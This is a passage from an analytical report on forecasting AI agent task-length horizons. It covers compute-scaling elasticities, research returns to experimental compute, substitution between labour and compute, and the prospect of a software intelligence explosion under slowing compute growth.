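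For Qwen, the researchers inferred horizons from benchmark scores with a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The method uses rough estimates of how long people need for a benchmark's questions to estimate the horizon that would produce a model's score. For Llama, they ran the models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

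A model can have very different horizons on different kinds of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The researchers therefore gave each combination of family and benchmark its own constant, but made all of them share one slope:

ln horizon = constant for the family and benchmark + γ ln training compute

The paper fits this equation to 30 data points, which span about four orders of magnitude in training compute. The shared slope has an R² of 0.906, so it explains 90.6% of the variation that remains after each combination gets its own constant. R² would be 1 only if the points for each combination fell on a straight line and all the lines were parallel.

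The lines level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens, and increased only the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion. Adding only parameters brings smaller and smaller gains because the fixed amount of text becomes the limit. A developer that wants the best model for a given amount of compute would increase the text and the parameters together. The developers of the leading models in METR's data probably kept a steadier balance between the two.

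To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The formula uses a model's number of parameters and amount of training text to predict its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. They calculated each model's loss, found the smallest amount of compute that could have reached that loss with the best balance of parameters and text, and used that amount in place of the actual compute.

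Calculating with the formula's published constants shows why this straightens the Llama line. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about nine times as much actual compute, but the adjusted figure rises about 17-fold because the smallest model was trained on far more text than was efficient for its size. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion takes almost six times as much actual compute, but the adjusted figure rises only about fivefold. The adjustment therefore widens the compute gap between the two smaller models and slightly narrows the gap between the two larger ones. The shared-slope R² rises to 0.949, and the slope is 0.454, which the researchers use for γ. At that value, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

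Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with a power law but not decisive, since they cover only two families and still show some levelling off. A high R² is weak evidence that the trend is straight, because a gentle curve can lie close to a straight line over a limited range. The 30 points are not independent, since the same model appears once for each benchmark. Some of the bend could come from the benchmarks. For example, if a benchmark has errors in its answer key, even a perfect model would score below 100%, and its inferred horizon would be too short.

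A separate set of estimates suggests that γ could be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, using only benchmark scores. They then fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute in each of three Llama families. Among models that METR had also tested, they found that

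horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

so multiplying the slope of each line by 3.69 gives an estimate of γ.

| Family | Capability gained per unit of ln compute | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The Llama 3.1 estimate nearly matches 0.454, but Ho and colleagues trust it least. It implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about 20-fold a year, compared with four- or fivefold for the other two families. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also warn that better algorithms might change the slope, but they had too little data to test this.

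A higher γ would make the forecast depend less on the link between experiments and algorithms, though it would not change the growth ratio, which comes from past trends. If the past ratio was 1 and halving compute growth did not affect algorithmic progress, horizon growth would still fall by 35% with a γ of 0.7, compared with 23% with a γ of 0.454.

### Why errors that compound could produce a power law

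Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple mechanism that would make the horizon a power law. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent fails each step with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

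An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the task length to about 138 steps. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, the number of steps rises as a power law with the same exponent.

However, the mechanism predicts too small a γ. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute if errors fall according to the Chinchilla formula, which would make γ only 0.15. For γ to be 0.454, errors would have to halve with every 4.6-fold increase in compute. The mechanism also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, whereas METR finds that it is a quarter to a sixth. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, and steps differ in difficulty, so it is not surprising that the simplest version of the mechanism fails.

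### If each increase in compute brings less

To check how much the levelling off could matter, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve in which γ changes with training compute:

γ = bC^ρ

where b and ρ are numbers estimated from the data. If ρ is zero, γ is constant. Their estimate of ρ is negative, so γ falls as models grow. The R² rises from 0.949 to 0.972, which means that the curve explains almost half of the variation that the straight line missed. That is a substantial improvement from one extra parameter, though it comes from the same small group of models.

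They then repeated the OpenAI forecast with this curve, choosing the value of λ/β that made the model best fit past horizons. The slowdown now delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The delay grows because a falling γ raises the compute that a milestone requires, and the developer acquires all of the additional compute after the slowdown begins, when growth is slow. The table shows this for an invented case in which an agent starts with a two-hour horizon and a growth ratio of 1. Compute grows at 1.19 a year for 2.5 years and at half that rate afterwards. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio rises by about a quarter in the first row (ρ = 0.1) and falls by about a fifth in the last (ρ = −0.1).

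| Returns to compute | Compute needed for one-month tasks | Years to reach them without a slowdown | Years with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 39 times today's | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 years |
| Constant | 84 times | 3.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 years |
| Falling | 345 times | 4.9 | 7.3 | 2.4 years |

If returns are rising, the agent gets most of the way to the milestone before compute growth slows, so the slowdown causes less delay. Whitfill and colleagues therefore describe the delays in their main forecast as a lower bound if returns are falling and an upper bound if they are rising.

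A curve with a negative ρ also puts a ceiling on the horizon. In the last row of the table, the horizon cannot exceed about 22,000 times its starting length, or roughly 22 working years, however much compute the developer adds. Nothing in the Llama and Qwen data comes near such a limit, so the ceiling comes from the formula the researchers chose. A different curve could fit the same 30 points equally well and have no ceiling.

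The falling γ is also hard to reconcile with the steady past growth of horizons, unless algorithmic progress sped up enough to hide the decline, which the model rules out. Another problem is that the variant lets γ fall with training compute alone, whereas the original equation, Y = F(AC), makes it depend on effective compute. If returns diminish along F, better algorithms would lower γ too, and it would fall faster than in the published variant. The seven-year delay is therefore better read as a sign of how sensitive the forecast is to a modest bend in the power law than as a second central estimate.

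### Comparisons between models of different ages

Plotting well-known models from different years gives a larger elasticity. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched METR's 50% horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found an elasticity of 0.694, with an R² of 0.73. At that elasticity, ten times as much compute would lengthen the horizon about fivefold, compared with 2.8-fold at a γ of 0.454.

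The post's author recognised that the larger figure includes the effect of better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for instance, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line through models of different ages attributes the effect of both to compute. In growth rates, its slope is

γ(g_C + g_A) / g_C = γ(1 + g_A/g_C)

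With γ at 0.454, a slope of 0.694 means that algorithms became about 3.4 times as efficient for each tenfold increase in training compute.

The slope also depends on which models are in the sample. The post's author found an elasticity of 0.509 and a much better fit using only GPT models, but there were just four of them. Differences between developers may account for some of the scatter in the larger sample. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If γ is 0.454, two models with the same training compute but a 61-fold difference in efficiency would have horizons that differ by a factor of 6.5.

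The same paper attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute. Frontier training compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000, while shared algorithmic advances raised efficiency 7.5-fold. If those proportions applied to the models in the forum post, algorithms would have added about a quarter to the logarithmic growth of effective compute, and the slope of 0.694 would correspond to a γ of 0.56. That lies between the estimate from Whitfill and colleagues and the higher ones implied by the older Llama families.

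*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not add an independent estimate, because its 46% share for algorithms comes from Whitfill and colleagues.

All these estimates come mostly from models whose training compute went mainly to predicting text. A reader of the forum post pointed out in a reply that reinforcement learning became a major part of training costs in 2025, and that the slope could change once developers spend as much on it as on text prediction. The two reasoning models in the post's chart, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above a line through the older GPT models. This could mean that reinforcement learning raises the line, makes it steeper, or both, but two models are too few to tell.

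### The choice of capability scale

Whether an elasticity is constant depends on how researchers measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so it gains about the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute. Its elasticity falls as compute grows, because the same number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher score.

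The percentages have no meaning because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The next table is based on that conversion and on the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points.

| Compute | Index | Index with 100 points subtracted | Time horizon |
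|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 140 | 40 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 8 hours |
| Elasticity on the two steps | 0.032, then 0.030 | 0.12, then 0.10 | 0.60 on both |

The three columns describe the same progress, but only the horizon has a constant elasticity. A forecaster using the index should instead hold constant the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Halving compute growth then halves the points gained each year, which is the same forecast as halving the horizon's growth rate, as long as five points still equal one doubling of the horizon.

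Game ratings work the same way. Fogelson and colleagues note that Elo ratings in games such as Hex and Connect Four rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Elo is a logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, a measure on which a player twice as strong as an opponent wins two games for every one it loses. Strength is therefore a power law in compute, while the player's chance of beating a fixed opponent levels off near 100%.

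The best scale depends on what the forecaster wants to know. In an example from Fogelson and colleagues, one software engineer checks an agent's work every few hours and cares about its success rate over that interval, which cannot exceed 100%. Another wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and can keep benefiting from longer horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead uses the share of AI research that AI can do, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of the work today, three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. A compute slowdown could therefore long delay a one-year horizon but have little effect on the share of work that AI can do.

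The horizon has a constant elasticity only if the time humans need keeps its present relation to difficulty. In the statistical model of Nguyen and Fithian, a task's difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, apart from the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Their direct estimates of each AI's ability, after rescaling, track the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. If ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, then

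γ = ability gained per unit of ln compute / difficulty added per unit of ln human time

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the current suite, to follow the same line. With no change in training, γ would double if difficulty rose half as fast beyond that length and halve if it rose twice as fast.

### The argument for faster-than-exponential horizons

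Some forecasters expect γ to rise because difficulty should increase more slowly for very long tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from one-year to two-year tasks depends more on planning, dividing a project into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Any long project uses these skills repeatedly, so an agent that can manage a year of work may need to learn little more to manage two. Each doubling of the horizon would then take a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the one before, and the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even if effective compute grew at a constant exponential rate.

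A second argument against a constant γ concerns AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it, so such an AI would have no finite horizon. A power law gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of compute, so if developers can build such an AI at all, γ must rise at some point. Kwa and colleagues raised this possibility when they introduced the measure.

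One way to put this into numbers is to assume that each doubling requires a fixed fraction, d, of the growth in ln effective compute that the previous doubling needed. If the first doubling needs an amount τ, all later doublings together with it need

τ + dτ + d²τ + … = τ / (1 − d)

which is finite whenever d is below 1. With d at 0.9, an infinite horizon needs only ten times as much growth in ln effective compute as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, as it does when γ is 0.454, the horizon becomes infinite after effective compute has grown about four million-fold. With d at 0.92, that becomes about 200 million-fold. Forecasters have used both values, and they chose them largely by judgement.

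A d below 1 can greatly shorten the delay from a compute slowdown, even well before the horizon becomes infinite. An agent with a two-hour horizon needs 6.4 doublings to reach one-month tasks. If each doubling needs 0.9 times as much effective compute growth as the last (d = 0.9), these take as much growth as 4.9 doublings at the original rate. If effective compute growth then halves after 2.5 years, one-month tasks are delayed by about four months, compared with 1.2 years under a power law.

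Critics of the end-point argument reply that the infinity comes from measuring tasks in human time. If researchers measured difficulty by the number of steps or subtasks instead, there would always be harder tasks, and even a very capable AI would have a finite horizon. The forecasters who make the argument largely accept this. They expect the ECI, for example, to keep rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute while time horizons accelerate. But the conversion rule is used to forecast METR's measure, which is based on human time, so the end-point argument still applies to it.

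A stronger reply is that even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it could follow a power law closely until shortly before then. The end-point argument therefore does not show that γ will rise before the horizon reaches one month. The argument from shared skills does suggest an earlier change, but it relies on intuitions about what long projects require. Those projects might also bring new difficulties, such as keeping track of months of earlier decisions, which would make each doubling harder.

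The available data cannot settle whether γ changes. The Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest that it falls, but those models are far too weak to attempt weeks-long projects. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, as they would if γ were rising, but reinforcement learning could have caused a similar acceleration without any change in γ. One forecaster who favours the argument for a rising γ expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months, longer than any in METR's suite.

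## The link between experimental compute and better algorithms

The forecast depends on the research returns, λ/β, keeping their past value, which Whitfill and colleagues take to be about 0.95. If algorithms stop improving in step with experimental compute, the growth ratio c = γ(1 + λ/β) changes even if γ stays constant.

### What would change the research returns

In the ideas equation, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at kE^λ/A^β a year. Because β is positive, ideas already get harder to find as A rises. The returns fall only if ideas start getting harder to find more quickly, which means a higher β. If λ is 0.95 and β rises from 1 to 1.5, λ/β drops from 0.95 to 0.63, and the horizon grows 16% more slowly for the same growth in compute.

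That could happen as researchers use up the easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of deleting duplicated text from training data, which researchers can do only once. Other gains have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code running on the chips is 50% efficient, researchers can at most double its efficiency.

A better research method raises k. If a new way of testing ideas makes every experiment twice as productive, efficiency grows twice as fast at first. Researchers then reach the harder ideas sooner, and growth falls back to λ/β times the growth of experimental compute. With β at 1, efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been and the horizon 1.37 times as long, a gain equal to about three months of progress at the old pace.

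Research methods would have to keep improving for the effect to last. If k grows at a rate g_k, it adds g_k/β to the rate of algorithmic progress, regardless of what happens to compute. A breakthrough could also lower β for a while by opening up a new area of easy gains, as reinforcement learning may have done. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that AI companies made faster progress in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in their compute costs.

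### Human researchers as a second input

Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which algorithmic progress depends on research staff, L. They replace experimental compute in the ideas equation with the product E^(1−w) L^w, where the weight w sets how much staff matters relative to compute. In the steady state, the horizon then grows at

g_Y = γ[(1 + (λ/β)(1 − w))g_R + (λ/β)w g_L]

where g_L is the growth rate of staff. The second term continues if compute growth slows and hiring does not.

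The paper sets w at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, and puts OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.47. The expression in square brackets is then 1.31g_R + 0.30. If research compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the expression equals 1.87. Halving compute growth lowers it to 1.08, a fall of 42%. γ doesn't affect this percentage because it multiplies both terms. The paper reports a fall of about 45%, but these inputs would give that figure only if compute had been growing almost eightfold a year.

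The weight of 0.67 may also be applied to the wrong input. It comes from Ho and Whitfill, who average OpenAI's compute and staff growth with two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on staff. With w at 0.33, the fall is 46%. The table shows both versions for different rates of past compute growth.

| Yearly growth of research compute before it halves | Fall in horizon growth if w = 0.67 | Fall in horizon growth if w = 0.33 |
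|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 38% | 44% |
| 3.3-fold | 42% | 46% |
| 5-fold | 44% | 47% |
| 8-fold | 45% | 48% |

If compute was growing faster, hiring accounted for less of the horizon's growth, and the fall is closer to 50%. The rate of staff growth affects the fall more. Ho and Whitfill use a rate of 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, with compute growing 3.3-fold, the fall is only 37% for a w of 0.67 and 44% for a w of 0.33. Cunningham and colleagues cite total staff growth of two- to threefold a year at leading developers between 2023 and 2025, so 1.6-fold may be too low.

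Even a fall of 37% is a large slowdown, lengthening the doubling time from seven months to 11, compared with 14 under the conversion rule. If compute stopped growing and staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon would double about every four years with the higher weight on labour and every eight with the lower one. Accounting for human researchers therefore reduces the forecast slowdown but does not eliminate it.

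### When AI systems do the research

AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce, because a developer can run more AI researchers by adding inference compute or finding algorithms that need less of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu count research labour as human staff plus the number of AI researchers the developer can run, which is proportional to algorithmic efficiency times inference compute.

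In the invented example below, human staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Compute grows 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so AI labour grows about tenfold.

| Year | Human researchers | AI labour, in researcher equivalents | Growth in total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 2.4-fold |
| 2 | 2,560 | 10,000 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 4,096 | 100,000 | 8.3-fold |

Compute grows at the same rate every year, but the growth rate of labour rises each year. Algorithmic progress therefore speeds up beyond the threefold rate assumed here, and the growth ratio rises. A ratio estimated from years when AI did almost no research would be too low for such a period.

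What happens next depends on the strength of the feedback. Once AI does nearly all the research, labour grows at g_A + g_R, the growth of algorithmic efficiency plus the growth of compute. Putting this into the steady state gives

g_A = (λ/β)(g_R + w g_A)

and solving for g_A gives

g_A = (λ/β)g_R / (1 − wλ/β)

If wλ/β is below 1, algorithmic progress is again proportional to compute growth, but at a higher ratio. With λ/β at 0.95 and γ at 0.454, c settles at 1.08 rather than 0.89 if w is 0.33, and at 1.64 if w is 0.67. Algorithmic progress still fades if compute stops growing.

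If wλ/β is above 1, there is no steady state. A 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more AI researchers, and their work eventually raises efficiency by more than another 1%. Progress then accelerates even if compute and human staff stay fixed. This is a software-only acceleration, or software intelligence explosion, and a compute plan would be of little help in predicting its timing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such acceleration occurs, and they regard their forecast as valid only until one begins.

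Uncertainty about the weight on labour, w, barely affected the calculation for human staff, but here it can determine whether acceleration occurs. Acceleration requires research returns above 1.5 if w is 0.67, and above 3 if w is 0.33. Besides the estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill have one for language models in general, which *Efficiency vs Capability* lists as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The central value is high enough for acceleration if w is 0.67, but far too low if w is 0.33.

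All of this assumes that enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability* rejects that assumption, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only the work per unit of compute increases, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If AI becomes able to do more tasks without that increase, the developer has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more of them.

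Acceleration therefore needs high enough returns on both. In the paper's simulations, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it is not a probability of acceleration. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which the conversion rule depends on.

### How fast algorithms have improved

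Most estimates of the research returns divide estimated algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain, by growth in research inputs. The table gives five figures.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All training, inferred from time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Pre-training, from 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Pre-training, rebuilt from separate innovations | 2.1-fold | not given |
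| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| All training, one researcher's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The first is from Whitfill and colleagues. Its interval is wide, but the growth ratio is less uncertain, because a higher estimate of algorithmic progress goes with a lower γ, and the two together must still match the horizon's past growth.

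The interval does affect the size of the slowdown if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and its growth then halved, while algorithms kept improving at their old pace. Horizon growth would fall by 26% at the central estimate of algorithmic progress, by 33% if algorithms had been improving twofold a year, and by 14% if they had been improving 37-fold a year.

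The tenfold guess comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also explains why the estimates are so poor. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can track a long trend. There is also little public data on the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, though the two models' designs are not that different. Epoch AI suggests two explanations, the first of which is better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model learning from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. If data explains most of the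 progress, then the conversion rule omits a research input, developers' spending on data, which need not slow down when compute does.

The second explanation is that some methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they compared transformers with older networks. They can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which is the source of the 2.1-fold figure in the table. On a logarithmic scale, about 88% of this gain comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the whole gain might be only 20-fold.

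*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.7-fold estimate, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. It tested whether the benefit of extra compute had changed over time and concluded that the effect was negligible. However, it modelled any change as a steady drift, which could miss a single jump such as the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured that jump directly, but they extrapolated from training runs many orders of magnitude smaller than those of leading models.

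If scale explains most past gains, an end to compute growth would slow algorithmic progress even with unlimited research labour. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers could miss good methods, because a method that helps only in large runs may look unpromising in small ones. The scale-independent part of their measured gain is 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 0.09 a year. Dividing that by 0.86 a year, the growth in research staff that *Efficiency vs Capability* uses, gives research returns of about 0.1, far too low for a software-only acceleration.

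This is probably too pessimistic for recent years. Epoch AI observed in a February 2026 essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

### Whether compute would still be the bottleneck

The equations above assume that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, and vice versa. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other, and it equals 1 in these equations. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research however much labour is added.

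In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that if labour and compute start with equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table's last column converts this limit into an eventual gain in the horizon, with γ at 0.454 and β at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up | Eventual gain in the horizon |
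|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 23-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution for US manufacturing is about 0.7. At that value, even unlimited AI labour would yield little more than one extra doubling of the horizon. With a β of 0.3, the gain would be about 14-fold, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise more slowly. After either gain, experimental compute would be the only input that mattered, and the conversion rule would hold again. The rule is therefore safest if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

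The case for a bottleneck is that machine learning researchers can seldom tell whether an idea works without running an experiment, and they need more experiments as ideas get harder to find. Davidson accepts this but thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from the wider economy. Those estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also reflect increases in the number of workers, but not in how smart or fast the workers are. Finally, firms substitute more easily in the long run because they have had time to reorganise production, and AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.

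Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment requires. A developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same compute. Both research inputs then grow with algorithmic efficiency, so a software-only acceleration requires only that λ/β be above 1, whatever the value of σ.

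However, in one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, only near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the largest training runs) count, and better algorithms do not change how many of these a given amount of compute can run. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But a leading developer's own experiments may matter more than the world's total, and in 2024 OpenAI still used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs.

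Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, the price of compute fell relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, developers should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The simple version of their model gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. The version with near-frontier experiments gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour alone achieves nothing.

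Neither number deserves much weight. The data contain only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. A regression on such data will tend to show that developers never substituted towards experiments, whether or not they could have. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

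Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates are judgements that rely on the same disputed values. But a forecaster who accepts even Davidson's 10% cannot be certain that the growth ratio will stay constant once research is automated.

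### Evidence from AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must raise research effort for progress to sustain itself. They assume research returns of 1 and estimate that each one-unit increase in the log of effective compute adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

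Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model with no clear benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

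The comparison depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. A twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, is only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. The average over 16 points could also understate the recent gain per point, since the latest models probably add more than earlier ones did.

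METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer models as materially speeding up software developers, whereas early-2025 models slowed down experienced ones. Controlled trials have also become harder to run. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial probably understates the gain.

AI has also improved at choosing what to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

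Evidence on sustained research is less favourable. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors had already optimised. These contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If this is typical, running more copies of the same agent quickly stops helping, and counting each copy as a researcher overstates the value of AI labour.

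AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the biggest gains where a program can easily check whether a change worked.

### Models in which the response to compute varies

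Some forecasters build the automation of research into their models, so the effect of compute on progress changes over time. The 33-parameter AI Futures Model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), treats labour and compute as slight complements, with a σ of about 0.87. Compute therefore becomes more important as AI labour becomes plentiful. If the two start with equal weight, a 100-fold increase in labour relative to compute raises compute's weight to about two thirds. In a later phase of the model, AI systems that are better than people at choosing experiments can speed up progress further.

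Thomas Kwa reduced this to eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). With X for compute and f for the share of research tasks that AI can do, the main equation is

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^p X^q A^(1−β)

The share of tasks AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 1. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f reaches one half, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each of them.

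In this model, the response of algorithms to compute is q/β when f is zero and rises as AI takes over more tasks. At the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, it goes from 1.06 with no automation to 1.32 close to full automation. With a γ of 0.454, this would raise the growth ratio from 0.93 to 1.06. The change is modest because Kwa gives labour a weight of only 12% to 35% and assumes that each further step of automation requires a large gain in effective compute. For the same reasons, the feedback never becomes strong enough to sustain an acceleration if compute stays flat.

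Algorithms still improve very quickly in Kwa's model, which assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then slows, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. Staff growth drops from twofold a year to 10% at about the same time. In the median simulation, AI can nonetheless do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032, a year before Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability. The two forecasts measure different things, but the gap is weaker evidence of disagreement about compute than it looks, because Kwa starts with algorithms improving fivefold a year, faster than the 3.5-fold estimate.

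The fastest of Kwa's simulations, which reach 99% automation around 2030, leave each human or AI researcher with much less compute than today. In simulations that take until about 2035, compute per researcher stays roughly the same. If research needs a minimum number of large experiments, the fast simulations would run into that limit first.

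## Lags and sudden changes in compute

Under the conversion rule, the horizon's growth rate changes as soon as compute growth does. In practice, algorithmic progress takes time to settle at a new rate, and developers take time to turn new chips into a released model. When compute growth slows, the horizon's growth therefore slows later than the rule implies. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge both delays but leave them out of their forecast for simplicity.

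### How fast algorithmic progress adjusts

In the ideas equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, adjusts according to

d ln(g_A)/dt = λg_E − βg_A

where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. The right side is zero in the steady state. The speed of adjustment is easiest to see in 1/g_A, because its distance from the steady-state value shrinks at a constant rate, λg_E. Half of the gap therefore closes in 0.693/(λg_E) years, or

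half-life of the gap = doubling time of experimental compute / λ

If experimental compute doubles every seven months and λ is 1, half of the gap closes in seven months. After the growth rate of compute halves, closing half of the gap takes 14 months.

A smaller λ makes the adjustment slower. The forecast depends only on the ratio λ/β, which is the same whether both exponents are 1 or both are 0.4, so λ can't be inferred from the forecast. The AI Futures Model assumes, based partly on a poll of AI researchers, that ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which implies a λ of 0.4. With that λ, the half-life is about 17 months at the old rate of compute growth and almost three years at half that rate.

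The table shows the effect on an agent that starts with a two-hour horizon, with compute growth halving after 2.5 years. The growth ratio is 1, γ is 0.5, and λ/β is 1.

| How algorithmic progress adjusts | Delay to one-month tasks | Delay to one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At once, as in the conversion rule | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
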